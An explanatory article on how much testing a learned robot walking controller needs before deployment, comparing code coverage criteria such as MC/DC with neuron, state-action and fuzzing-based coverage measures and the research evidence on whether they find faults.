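# How much testing is enough for a learned robot controller before it is deployed

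## What does test coverage mean when behaviour was learned, not written?

Test coverage measures how much of a system a set of tests has exercised. Software engineers use it to decide when to stop testing. A coverage criterion lists what the tests must exercise, such as the lines of a program, and sets how much of the list they must cover. Coverage has been used since the 1960s, and it assumes that a person wrote down the system's behaviour.

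Many robots now use learned controllers. A controller, or policy, is the function that turns what a robot senses into what its motors do. In a learned controller, this function is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions whose numbers (the weights) are set by training. The network has no written rules for a tester to check off, so test coverage needs a different definition.

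Suppose a hospital wants a four-legged robot, about the size of a large dog, to carry medicines and samples along its corridors. Ordinary software plans the route and locks the lid, while a trained network controls the walking. Fifty times a second, the network uses the joint angles, the tilt of the body and a rough height map of the floor ahead to compute commands for twelve motors. The hospital has to know how much testing is enough before the robot walks near patients, some of whom are on crutches.

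### Coverage of written code

For the ordinary software there is an established answer. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, written for aviation engineers, describe coverage as the exit criterion of testing: it defines what "enough" means. They set out a ladder of criteria, and one rule from the invented robot shows the rungs. The robot should stop if the camera reports an obstacle and either the motion detector reports movement or the range sensor reports something close:

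`stop if obstacle and (moving or close)`

Statement coverage requires every statement to run at least once. A single test with a moving obstacle achieves this, but it would pass even if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and". Decision coverage, which is closely related to branch coverage, requires a test in which the robot stops and one in which it does not. This is better, but a program that ignores the range sensor can still pass both tests.

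Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) closes this gap. It requires tests showing that each condition, on its own, can change the outcome. Four tests do it here:

| Test | Obstacle | Moving | Close | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | stop |
| 2 | no | yes | no | go on |
| 3 | yes | no | no | go on |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | stop |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the obstacle signal, tests 1 and 3 only in the motion signal, and tests 3 and 4 only in the range signal. The result differs within each pair. A program without the range sensor now fails test 4.

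Trying every combination of the three inputs would take eight tests. In general, MC/DC needs at least n + 1 tests for n inputs, while trying all combinations takes 2ⁿ. NASA's software handbook recommends MC/DC where testing every combination is impractical. The difference is small for three inputs, but two of the logical expressions that Hayhurst and colleagues list from five airborne units had 36 or more conditions. Testing every combination of 36 separate inputs would take about 69 billion tests, or about 22 years at a hundred tests per second. DO-178B, the aviation guidance that the tutorial explains, therefore calls for MC/DC rather than all combinations, and only for level A, its most critical class of software.

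Engineers first derive the tests from the requirements and run them, and only then look at which code never ran. That code points to a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that nobody asked for. Coverage is informative because someone wrote each piece of code for a reason, and a reviewer can find that reason.

Even for written code, coverage doesn't reveal situations the programmers left out. Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015), in *Situation coverage*, imagine a courier robot whose software distinguishes dry, wet and icy weather. Tests can exercise all three cases without showing that the software doesn't handle snow, because there is no snow code to leave uncovered. Testing every requirement also misses the problem if nobody wrote a requirement about snow. Alexander and colleagues call the stated rationale for trusting modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) in safety-critical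 work "extremely flimsy", but they find its use in aviation justifiable as one part of a broader safety effort.

### Why one trial covers all the code of a network

A neural network consists of layers of small units, the neurons. In the most common design each neuron adds up the values from the layer before, multiplied by its weights, and passes the sum on if it is positive and zero otherwise:

v = max(0, b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …)

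Here b is a fixed offset learned in training. The program that runs the network is a short loop that repeats this formula, and the same lines run whether the floor is dry, wet or missing. The invented robot's walking code is therefore fully covered after its first fiftieth of a second. MC/DC does not help, because the formula contains only one condition, whether the sum is above zero, and with thousands of neurons it will almost certainly be true for some and false for others within a single pass.

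Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found in *DeepXplore* that, for most of the networks they tested, one randomly picked input gave 100 percent code coverage while activating fewer than 10 percent of the neurons. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) explain in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* that the program's control flow does not represent what the network learned. That knowledge is stored in the weights, which a coverage tool treats as data.

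*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) compares aircraft certification with the governance of AI and finds that trained networks break traceability, the practice of linking each requirement to the design and code that carry it out. A trained network's "source code" is in effect its training process and weights. The requirements document specifies neither, so nobody can trace the network's output back to a requirement. A network with fixed weights usually gives the same output for the same input, so the paper's other objection, that networks do not, is weaker.

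### How training produces a controller

What a tester can expect of a learned controller depends on how its developers made it. In reinforcement learning, the controller improves by trial and error, mostly in simulation. The developers write a reward, a formula that scores each moment, and an algorithm adjusts the controller's weights to raise the expected total score of a run. The hospital robot's reward might add points for keeping the commanded speed and subtract points for falls and wasted power, with no term for wet floors.

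Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how the company trained a walking controller for a two-legged commercial robot. Figure simulated thousands of copies of the robot in parallel, each with different physical properties, and exposed them to varied terrain, trips, slips and shoves. A single network learned to control all of them. The reward combined resemblance to recorded human walking with terms for speed, power use and robustness to disturbances. Simulating years of walking took a few hours, and the network then ran on real robots without further training. Figure notes that a policy from simulation "is guaranteed to work only on these simulated robots". Even this overstates the guarantee, because training of this kind raises the average score and does not ensure that any particular run will succeed.

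Self-supervised learning needs no reward because the data supply the targets. The network predicts a hidden part of a recording, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the error. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained a network at Meta this way on more than a million hours of internet video. They then used less than 62 hours of unlabelled robot video to train a second network, which predicts how a scene will change if the robot takes a given action. To control a robot arm, the system searches for actions whose predicted results come closest to a picture of the goal. It picked up and placed objects in two laboratories from which it had no training data. Because this controller combines a predictor with a search, a tester has to examine them together.

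More recent designs merge prediction and control further. The tutorial *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) describes four ways to do this. They range from generating a video of the future and inferring actions from it to using video prediction only as an extra training task. According to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), the field has moved towards single networks that output future images and actions together. Such networks leave testers even fewer separate parts to inspect.

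Many systems combine learning from demonstrations with learning from practice. π*0.6 (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, began as a large model that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into arm movements. The company pretrained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, tuned it to each task with further demonstrations, and then let robots practise. People marked each attempt as a success or failure and sometimes took over to correct a mistake. A second network learned to estimate how far each moment was from success, and these estimates showed which of the controller's past actions had helped. On some of the hardest tasks, the failure rate roughly halved. Every round of practice changes the controller's weights, so test results for the previous version do not automatically hold for the new one.

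### Why errors compound

A robot's action changes what it senses next, whereas a network that labels photographs can get one wrong without changing the next. If the hospital robot puts a foot down slightly too far to the left, its body tilts, and the next input is one that a well-placed foot would not have produced.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show how errors can compound in a controller that learned by copying an expert. If the controller errs with probability ε at each step in situations like those the expert saw, its expected number of mistakes over T steps can reach T²ε, rather than Tε, because a single early mistake may lead into unfamiliar territory where every later step goes wrong too. For the invented robot, with an error rate of one in ten thousand and ten seconds of walking (500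 steps), Tε is 0.05 mistakes and T²ε is 25. The higher figure is a worst case, and it shrinks if the robot recovers easily. To reduce the problem, Ross and colleagues propose letting the learner act, recording the situations it gets into, asking the expert what to do there, and training again on the enlarged data.

For continuous movements, the worst case is more severe. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error of a smooth, deterministic imitator can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the system itself damps out disturbances. Training data that spread widely enough around the expert's path avoid the problem. In the paper's simulations, richer kinds of policy, such as those that commit to several actions at a time, also avoided it.

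These proofs cover imitation without practice. A network that learned to walk by reinforcement has stumbled many times in training and has had the chance to learn to recover, so the bounds do not apply to it directly. But its action at each time step still affects the steps that follow. Testing thousands of separate sensor readings, each against a correct motor command, would therefore miss failures that build up over seconds, which makes a whole run the natural unit of testing.

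### The terms of a robot test

A trial is one run of the robot, real or simulated, from a starting condition to an end. The oracle is the rule for deciding whether the trial passed. For the hospital robot, the rule could be that it reached the ward within four minutes, did not fall and touched nobody. Oracles are harder to write than they look, because unclear cases also need a verdict, such as when the robot stumbles but recovers or a patient has to step aside. Bernot, Gaudel and Marre (1991), in *Software Testing based on Formal Specifications*, treat the oracle as a distinct part of the test and point out that for some properties no oracle may exist, because nothing observable shows whether the property holds.

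The operational design domain states the conditions in which the robot is meant to work. For the hospital robot, these might include vinyl and carpet, ramps of up to five degrees, day and night lighting, and people with beds and wheelchairs, but no stairs. The operational profile adds how often each condition occurs. If 3 percent of the robot's walking is on floors still damp from cleaning (an invented figure), a thousand trials on dry vinyl do not test the robot in that condition.

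Researchers have proposed four alternatives to code coverage for learned controllers. The first counts how many of the network's neurons the tests activate. The second looks at which of the robot's states and actions the tests cover, meaning the postures and speeds it passes through and the commands it gives there. The third covers situations, which are combinations of outside conditions and events, such as a bed coming out of a doorway beside a damp ramp. The fourth concerns the probability of failure. It has no list of items to cover, and the trials must instead show that failures are rare enough in the operational profile. These measures can disagree. For example, ten thousand faultless trials in one dry corridor are good statistical evidence about that corridor but cover very few situations.

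### The uniformity hypothesis

All of this assumes that if a program is correct for one value in a group, it is correct for every value in the group. Nobody can try every distance at which an obstacle might appear, so test 4 in the table above uses one, say 40 centimetres, to stand for all close obstacles. Bernot and colleagues named this assumption the uniformity hypothesis. They concede that it is "a strong hypothesis" and may look unreasonable, but it spells out what testers commonly take for granted. The more a tester assumes, the fewer tests are necessary. A tester who assumes next to nothing runs every possible test, while one who assumes that the program is correct runs none. *Formal Methods for Software Testing*, which draws on the same kind of theory, adds a practical reason for writing the assumptions down, which is that testers can then see where a proof or further tests are needed.

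Alexander and colleagues apply the hypothesis to robots. Treating two situations as equivalent means claiming that the robot will behave the same way in both, or at least fail in the same way. A coverage criterion can be convincing only if this claim is at least close to true.

For written code, there is usually good reason to believe that a test on one input also covers similar inputs. The same instructions run at 40 centimetres and at 39, and where the behaviour changes, there is a line of code that changes it. There are exceptions, such as a division by zero at one exact value, but a reader of the program can look for them. A network has no such lines to inspect, and its output can change sharply between inputs that people would group together. Pei and colleagues show a steering network that correctly turns left on one image of a road but turns right, into the guardrail, on a slightly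 darker copy.

DeepXplore found thousands of such cases by searching for them, which proves that they exist but not that a robot will often meet them. The networks it tested read inputs such as images and malware files, whereas the invented robot walks mainly by sensing its joints and tilt. But recent tests of complete robot policies also found failures, without altering pixels. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026) puts five current policies through the same eight tasks with and without mirrors in the scene, and reports that a simple mirror makes them fail. *OGAM* (2026), a study of robots that follow verbal instructions, recombined the actions and objects available in a scene into new commands. Four policies completed none of the 24 feasible commands, so success on the standard benchmark tasks would not have predicted success on any of them.

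Testers should therefore check the hypothesis in each case. Physics can provide a reason for a grouping. For example, friction determines whether a foot slips, so it makes sense to group damp floors by friction and not by colour. Testers can then run several trials at different points within one group. If some pass and others fail, either the group is too coarse or the outcome depends on chance. Sensor noise and small differences in footing can make the same robot pass one trial and fail another from what looks like the same start. If chance is the cause, the situations in a group can share at most a failure rate, and one passed trial gives little information about that rate.

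### Training coverage is not test coverage

Developers of learned controllers often cite the breadth of training, such as thousands of simulated bodies or a million hours of video. This breadth is valuable, and Simchowitz and colleagues' result on widely spread data gives one reason why, but it describes only what the network had the opportunity to learn. Checking whether the network learned it requires a trial with the finished weights and an oracle.

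The two kinds of coverage also tend to have the same gaps. Pei and colleagues describe the common practice of splitting one dataset at random into training and test sets. Whatever the dataset lacks is then missing from both. The same happens if the makers of the hospital robot test it in the simulator that trained it. If that simulator has no loose cables on the floor, the network has never practised stepping over one, and no simulated trial will reveal the gap. On-robot practice of the kind that Amin and colleagues use raises a related problem. The attempts took place in the real world and are marked pass or fail, so they look like test results. But they come from earlier versions of the controller, and the current version has trained on them, so a fair test of it needs new trials.

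## Does exercising more of the network show that it has been tested?

A single input runs all of a network's code, so researchers instead measure coverage of its neurons, whose activity differs from test to test. Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage in 2017, and many variants have followed. These measures are not difficult to compute. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) provides a tool that reports six of them and applies it to image classifiers and to TaxiNet, a network used in autonomous systems. However, most of the experiments below suggest that tests with higher coverage do not find more faults.

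### Counting active neurons

A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold t in at least one test:

neuron coverage = (neurons with output above t in at least one test) / (all neurons)

Suppose the invented robot's network had only five neurons, and each neuron's output ranged from 0 to 1 during training. A tester records the five outputs at one instant on a level floor and another on a ramp. The numbers in this example are invented.

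| Input | N1 | N2 | N3 | N4 | N5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level floor | 0.82 | 0 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Ramp | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0 | 0 | 0.23 |

With a threshold of 0, the two inputs cover four of the five neurons, or 80 percent. With a threshold of 0.5, they cover only N1 and N2, or 40 percent. A coverage figure therefore means little unless the tester states the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) measured eight real networks and found that the same images covered 86 percent of the neurons on average at a threshold of 0, and about 1 percent at 0.75.

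The argument for the measure is that different neurons respond to different features of the input, so a test that activates new neurons exercises something the network has learned that earlier tests did not. Pei and colleagues found some support for this in a network of 268 neurons that classifies handwritten digits. Each image activated about 84 neurons. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, compared with 46 for two images of different digits.

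Plain neuron coverage ignores how strongly a neuron responds. In the table, N1 is covered after the level floor, and its different value on the ramp adds nothing. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, therefore record the lowest and highest output of each neuron on the training data, divide that range into k equal sections, and count the sections that the tests reach:

k-section coverage = (sections reached, added up over all neurons) / (k × number of neurons)

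With k = 4, the two inputs in the table reach 8 of 20 sections, or 40 percent. With k = 10, they reach 9 of 50, or 18 percent. Ma and colleagues found that coverage also fell as k rose in a small digit-recognition network, where 10,000 test images covered 70.4 percent of the sections at k = 1,000 and 39.7 percent at k = 10,000. For two larger networks, they used 5,000 images. Each image can reach only one section per neuron, so at k = 10,000 these images could cover at most half the sections. They covered 13.5 and 22.8 percent.

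Ma and colleagues also count how many neurons the tests push above or below their training range. This may be the more useful measure for a robot, because an output outside that range suggests an unfamiliar situation. In the digit network, ordinary test images reached 9.1 percent of these outer regions. Coverage rose to 16.2 percent when the researchers added adversarial images, which an algorithm has altered slightly so that the network mislabels them. Ma and colleagues interpret such increases as a sign that higher coverage goes with a better chance of finding defects. But they had doubled the number of images, and adding tests can never lower this measure, so new ordinary images might also have raised it.

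### Controllers that act over time

A robot's network runs many times in a single trial, so testers have to choose the period over which they count active neurons. *Does Neuron Coverage Matter for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Trujillo, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues, 2020) uses two measures. The first is the share of neurons active at one time step. The second is cumulative: the share that have been active at any step so far, across all the runs. In ten minutes of walking, the hospital robot's network would process 30,000 inputs, and the cumulative figure would include every neuron that any of them activated. It would not record the order in which neurons became active, so a stumble that ends in a recovery and one that ends in a fall could produce the same figure.

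Trujillo and colleagues tested the idea on a standard exercise in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth in a valley to get up a hill. At each step the network accelerates the car left or right, or does neither. They trained two networks of different design in five rounds of 1,000 runs, with at most 200 steps per run. After each successful training run they did 20 test runs.

The first network activated an average of 95 percent of its neurons in training, and the second 86 percent. In the test runs, however, the first got the car up the hill 42 percent of the time and the second 77 percent. The first network also had lower cumulative coverage in testing, despite its higher coverage in training. Within each network, activating more neurons was not associated with more reward. The correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.06 for the first network and −0.56 for the second.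 Trujillo and colleagues explain that exploring widely activates many neurons but also includes many actions that do not help the car reach the top.

This preliminary study of two networks on a toy problem compared coverage with reward, which measures how well the controller performs. A tester needs to know whether tests with higher coverage expose more failures of the same controller, and that comparison doesn't show this.

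In *Bridging the Gap Between Models in RL*, Tappler and Lorber (2024) examined this question more directly by testing an agent trained by reinforcement learning to play the video game Super Mario Bros. They first used an algorithm to learn a Markov decision process, a model that gives the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability of each next state. They then used this model to select tests in several ways, and compared the failures found and the neurons activated. Carefully selected tests found more failures but did not necessarily have high neuron coverage, so ranking tests by coverage would not reliably have identified the best ones.

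*Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) also warns that neuron coverage may not help generate tests for systems that make a series of decisions. The warning is based on earlier studies, including the one by Trujillo and colleagues, so it is not independent evidence.

### Does raising the figure find more faults?

Pei and colleagues searched for errors by altering images of digits until several networks disagreed about them. They ran the search with and without the additional aim of activating new neurons. In three experiments with 2,000 starting images each, this aim raised coverage by only one or two percentage points and made the altered images more varied, but the search found 10 to 14 percent fewer disagreements. They consider the gains worth the loss, since many of the lost cases could be repeats of the same underlying error.

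Harel-Canada and colleagues ran a much larger experiment. They modified two standard methods of making adversarial images so that the methods also activated more neurons, and generated 2,095 test suites of 100 images each. Six of their eight networks classified images and two predicted steering angles for a car. The researchers calculated 64 correlations between neuron coverage and each of three properties of a good test suite, and called a correlation strong if it was 0.7 or higher.

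| Property | Strong positive correlations, of 64 | Negative correlations, of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 2 | 33 |
| Natural-looking images | 1 | 44 |
| Even spread of the network's answers | 3 | 21 |

Both strong results for faults came from the same digit network. For the steering networks, which are the closest of the eight to robot control, the correlations with faults lay between −0.45 and 0.30. The result for natural-looking images also matters for robots. A test that feeds the walking network joint angles that the robot's legs cannot reach may activate new neurons, but a failure on that test would not matter to the hospital.

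The design of the experiment explains some of the negative results. The search had to both fool the network and activate more neurons, and these aims competed. As the researchers gave more weight to activating neurons, the share of images that fooled the network fell from 65 to 35 percent. This conflict does not arise when someone collects tests by walking a robot through corridors. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the goal of test generation, but they do not call it useless.

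The favourable results have a similar weakness. *DeepGauge* also relied on adversarial images, and *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the faults credited to high coverage more likely came from the adversarial search itself. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have hardly evaluated these measures on any other kind of fault, such as an ordinary input that the network gets wrong. Neither the favourable nor the unfavourable experiments provide much evidence about ordinary inputs, which are the hospital's main concern because a damp floor is more likely to cause a fall than someone tampering with the robot's sensor readings.

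Kim and colleagues recommend judging coverage measures by real faults or, until someone assembles a good collection of those, by faults that researchers plant on purpose. They tried this with 101 deliberately flawed versions of an image classifier. The original test images exposed 44 of them, and a set of slightly altered images, none of which had changed the original network's answer, exposed 46. The difference is small, but it shows that tests which find nothing wrong with one version of a network can still be useful for checking the next, which matters for robots that continue to practise after release.

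### Measures that carry more meaning

Researchers who still see value in looking inside the network reply that plain neuron coverage treats every neuron as equally important. Several newer measures try to correct this:

- Surprise coverage compares the neurons' outputs in a test with their outputs on the training data. The greater the distance, the more surprising the test. Testers divide the scale of surprise into intervals and try to reach each one.
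- Importance-driven coverage, from Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, concentrates on the neurons that contribute most to the network's output.
- Path coverage follows the network's internal route to a decision, much as a tester of written code follows the branches of a program.
- Causal coverage uses statistical tests to find out which neurons influence which others, and checks whether the tests exercise those links.

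On a sticky hospital floor, the robot might activate the same neurons as in training, but in new proportions. Neuron coverage would not change, but a surprise score could flag the trial as new. Testers could then run more trials on sticky floors. To compute the score, they would need records of the network's outputs in training, which the manufacturer may have but the hospital probably does not. The robot may also perform well in a surprising trial, so testers can use the score to decide where to look, but they still need the oracle to judge the result. Gerasimou and colleagues report that their measure was effective on several systems, but they too used adversarial images in the evaluation.

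A more refined measure can also lose the properties that let testers use coverage to decide when to stop. Kim and colleagues show this for Neural Coverage, a 2023 measure based on how widely neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Two more tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5, so adding tests can lower the measure. Its designers proposed ignoring tests that lower the figure, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest figure was up to 10 percent below the highest. Neural Coverage also has no maximum, so testers cannot tell from it when they have done enough.

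Research has not settled whether greater coverage makes testing more likely to find errors. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers published up to April 2025, describes this link as the method's underlying assumption and lists the correlation between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open challenge. The survey selected papers that contribute to coverage-guided testing, where one would expect to find the method's supporters, so it is significant that the link is still open.

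### Reading a high or a low figure

High neuron coverage shows only that few neurons stayed inactive throughout the tests. It doesn't show that the network responded correctly, because coverage counts a neuron whether the trial passed or failed. Pei and colleagues started from 12 road images and reached full coverage of three steering networks in 10 to 12 seconds each, excluding some layers whose neurons were hard to activate. They used images on which the networks disagreed, so some of the answers were wrong even though coverage was full. If a hospital required 95 percent neuron coverage before release, a manufacturer might meet the requirement in an afternoon without making the robot any safer.

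High neuron coverage also doesn't show which combinations of neurons have been tested. Suppose one neuron in the walking network responds to a tilted body and another to a slipping foot. A trial on a dry ramp and a trial on a damp level floor would cover both neurons without the robot ever slipping while tilted. If each of n neurons can be on or off, the network has up to 2ⁿ patterns of activity, and full neuron coverage may need only a few of them.

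A figure may be low because the threshold is high, the sections are narrow or the tests are few. Some neurons may also respond only to inputs that the robot will never receive, and testers don't need to activate those. The figure becomes informative when testers compare it with the network's activity in training. If a neuron was often active in training but never in the tests, the tests have missed something that the network encountered in training. The developers can look up which training runs activated that neuron. If most of those runs took place on ramps, the testers know to add trials on ramps.

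## Can testers count the states a controller has passed through?

Testers who learn little from counting neurons can look at the robot's states and actions instead. A state is the set of numbers that describe the robot's posture and motion at one instant, and an action is the set of commands the controller then sends to the motors. A simulator can record both at every step, so testers don't have to inspect the network's internals.

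### Criteria for states and actions

Shi, Yin and Zheng proposed several criteria of this kind in 2024 for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. All of them start from the ranges that the controller explored in training. If one knee of the hospital robot bent between 20 and 140 degrees in training, those two figures set the limits for that variable. Guo and colleagues describe the criteria in their survey:

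- Boundary coverage checks whether the tests reach the limits of the explored range. There is one version for states and one for actions.
- k-section coverage works like the neuron measure of the same name, but with sections of the explored range. It also has a version for states and one for actions.
- State-action coverage reports how many of all possible combinations of a state and an action occur in the tests.
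- Optimized state coverage takes the state variables singly, in pairs or in larger groups, and reports the share of their combined sections that the tests visit.

Tests of a controller with fixed weights will leave most state-action combinations uncovered, however long they run, because the controller usually gives one command for one exact input. Testers would not want some of these combinations to occur, such as a long stride while the body is tipping over.

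### Why the grid stays almost empty

A rough calculation for the invented robot shows how large these spaces are. Its state has 36 variables, made up of twelve joint angles, twelve joint speeds, and 12 more for the position, orientation and motion of the body. Dividing each variable's range into 10 sections gives a grid of 10³⁶ cells. At 50 states per second, the robot passes through a billion states in about 231 days of walking. Even if each state fell into a different cell, they would cover only one part in 10²⁷ of the grid. A million simulated robots walking for the same time would raise this to one part in 10²¹. State-action coverage is even harder to achieve, because twelve motor commands with 10 sections each bring the number of combinations to 10⁴⁸.

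The robot can't reach most of the empty cells. For example, it can't stand on a level floor with all four legs straight and its body 10 centimetres above the ground. Nobody knows how many cells are reachable, so testers can't calculate what fraction of them they have covered. A billion states could cover up to 1 percent of the reachable cells if one cell in 10²⁵ is reachable, but at most a ten-millionth if one in 10²⁰ is.

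Using the ranges from training doesn't solve this problem. A combination of values can be impossible even when each value is within its range. The ranges also miss states that training missed. If the robot never tilted 30 degrees in the simulator, that tilt lies outside the grid, although it could happen in a corridor.

Pairs of variables are more manageable. The 36 variables form 630 pairs, which have 63,000 cells in total when each variable is divided into 10 sections. Each state the robot passes through fills 630 cells, one per pair. An engineer can plot one pair, such as body tilt against sideways speed, and judge which of the empty cells the robot could reach. Pair coverage would also show that the robot had never slipped while tilted, which neuron coverage can miss. Showing that it had never slipped while tilted and with one leg raised requires groups of three variables, which have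 about 7 million cells. *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) instead proposes projecting the states onto fewer dimensions, which makes postures that differ only in the discarded dimensions look the same.

State coverage also depends on how well the controller works. A robot that keeps stumbling passes through more postures than one that walks steadily, so higher coverage for a new version may mean that the controller has got worse. Testers can use coverage to compare two sets of tests for the same controller, but not to compare two controllers.

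### Estimating how familiar a run is

Instead of counting cells, testers can estimate how much a new run resembles earlier ones. MDPFuzz, a tool that Pang, Yuan and Wang introduced in 2022, works this way. It is a fuzzer, a program that finds faults by altering inputs at random and keeping the promising ones. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, describe its steps:

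1. The tool draws random starting states, runs the controller from each, and records the total reward and the sequence of states.
2. It repeats each run from a slightly different start. The change in reward is the sensitivity of that start.
3. It picks one of the recorded starts, favouring sensitive ones, alters it and runs the controller again.
4. If the run ends in a failure, the tool saves the altered start as a fault.
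5. If not, it keeps the altered start for further use when the run earned less reward than the original or when its sequence of states was unfamiliar. Then it returns to step 3.

The estimate of familiarity is a product with one factor for each state in the run:

familiarity = p(s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀) × p(s₂ | s₁) × …

Here p(s₀) is high if many earlier states lie close to the run's first state, and p(s₁ | s₀) is high if earlier runs often moved from a state like s₀ to one like s₁. The tool estimates these densities by fitting one sum of bell curves to single states and another to pairs of consecutive states. It counts a run as unfamiliar if the product is below a threshold such as 0.01, and then updates the curves with that run.

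Unlike a count of cells or active neurons, this measure accounts for the order of events. But multiplying hundreds of factors makes the result extremely small or large. Suppose that a ten-second run of the hospital robot has 500 states and, for simplicity, that p(s₀) is 1. The product is about 10⁻²³ if all the other factors are 0.9, and about 5 × 10²⁰ if they are all 1.1, which is possible because densities can exceed 1. Mazouni and Gotlieb found in practice that most values were close to zero or infinity, so changing the threshold made little difference.

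### MDPFuzz without its coverage measure

Pang, Yuan and Wang reported that MDPFuzz found more faults with the familiarity measure than without it. Mazouni and Gotlieb tried to reproduce this and found serious bugs in the original code. In one task, the tool stored the final states of its runs instead of the starting states, so new tests began where old ones had ended. After fixing the code, they ran the tool with and without the measure for equal time on the four original tasks. It found more faults without the measure in every task except the one in CARLA, a driving simulator.

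An equal time limit favours the simpler version, which spends no time estimating familiarity. Mazouni and Gotlieb also rewrote the tool from scratch and removed that advantage by giving each version 5,000 tests on seven tasks. The version without the measure found at least as many faults in every task. It found 175 percent more in a task about avoiding aircraft collisions and 33 percent more in CARLA, and the other five tasks showed no significant difference. The measure more than doubled the total running time in every task except CARLA. None of twenty other combinations of settings justified using it. The two experiments gave opposite results for CARLA, each based on three repetitions, so they are weak evidence about that task.

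Both versions beat random testing in six of the seven tasks. The simpler version's advantage can come only from the other parts of the method, which favour sensitive starts and keep those that lower the reward. In the seventh task, landing a spacecraft, the controller failed in only about 0.5 percent of cases, and both versions did no better than random testing. Mazouni and Gotlieb then tried four million evenly spaced starting forces and found that the failures were clustered, so a guided search should have had an advantage in this task too.

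### The comparison of July 2026

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods with random testing on three tasks: driving a weak car up a hill, walking on two legs over rough ground, and driving in CARLA. Each method had 12 hours per task, and every experiment was run five times. A crash counted only if a second, independently trained controller completed the same test, which excludes tests that no controller could complete. The table gives the average number of distinct crashes.

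| Method | How it chooses tests | Hill | Walking | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | alters sensitive starts | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 |
| Random testing | draws starts at random | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 |
| QDFuzz | searches for varied behaviour | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 |
| G-Model | generates unusual starts with a trained network | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 |
| CureFuzz | favours runs that a network predicts badly | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 |
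| SeqDivFuzz | cuts short runs that resemble earlier ones | 1,048 | 97 | 77 |

MDPFuzz came first in all three tasks. This seems to contradict the replication, but Kang and colleagues used an updated version of the tool in response to it. They did not compare the tool with and without its familiarity measure, so their result can't show whether the measure helps. They attribute the tool's lead largely to its speed. MDPFuzz beat random testing at walking and driving in both studies, but only the replication has evidence on the effect of coverage.

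Differences in speed explain much of the table. In the walking task, random testing completed about 445,000 tests in 12 hours and SeqDivFuzz about 7,400. The two differed much less in how often a test exposed a crash, at 1.8 percent for random testing and 1.3 percent for SeqDivFuzz. QDFuzz had the highest rate, at 5.6 percent. On a real robot, where each trial takes minutes and a fall may break something, the rate per test would matter more than the total number of crashes found.

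Kang and colleagues' figures only partly support their claim that SeqDivFuzz finds the most varied crashes. They grouped similar crashes in two ways, by starting conditions and by the path the robot took. SeqDivFuzz had the most groups by starting conditions on the hill (2.8 on average) and in walking (8.0), while CureFuzz had the most in driving. But SeqDivFuzz had only 2.0 groups by path in walking, compared with 16.4 for QDFuzz and 15.8 for random testing. The paper's text describes the 8.0 as variety of paths, but its table lists it under starting conditions.

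MDPFuzz's 11,945 walking crashes formed about 13 groups by path, and its 291 driving crashes formed only two. Kang and colleagues looked at examples from two of the walking groups and found forward falls from an unstable stance in one and backward falls in the other. A list of about 13 ways of falling would be more useful than the total number of crashes to the engineers who have to repair the hospital robot.

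### Searching for variety

QDFuzz uses quality-diversity search, which looks for many different solutions to a problem at once. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) adapted this search to controller testing in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*. The tester picks two numbers that describe how a run went, such as the hospital robot's average tilt and average speed. These form the axes of a grid, and each run goes into the cell that matches its behaviour. If the cell already holds a run, the tool keeps whichever earned less reward, on the assumption that it came closer to failure. The tool then alters the starting states of the runs it has kept and tests the controller from those.

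The grid in these experiments had 2,500 cells (50 by 50). Some may be unreachable, as in the larger grid, but testers can still track how quickly tests reach new cells. When further tests reach almost none, testers have a practical reason to stop, though this covers only the two numbers they chose for the grid.

With 5,000 tests per task, a standard form of the search called MAP-Elites found more faults than random testing in all three tasks: 30 percent more for a two-legged walker, up to 206 percent more for the spacecraft and up to 12 percent more for a simulated taxi. It also reached 7 to 14 percent more cells. Variety of faults was measured by the number of cells containing failures. MAP-Elites filled 189 percent more of these in the spacecraft task, but showed no significant advantage in the other two. Even in the spacecraft task, the craft often hit the same edge of the landscape after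 first touching the ground in different places, and these counted as different failures because the grid recorded only the first contact.

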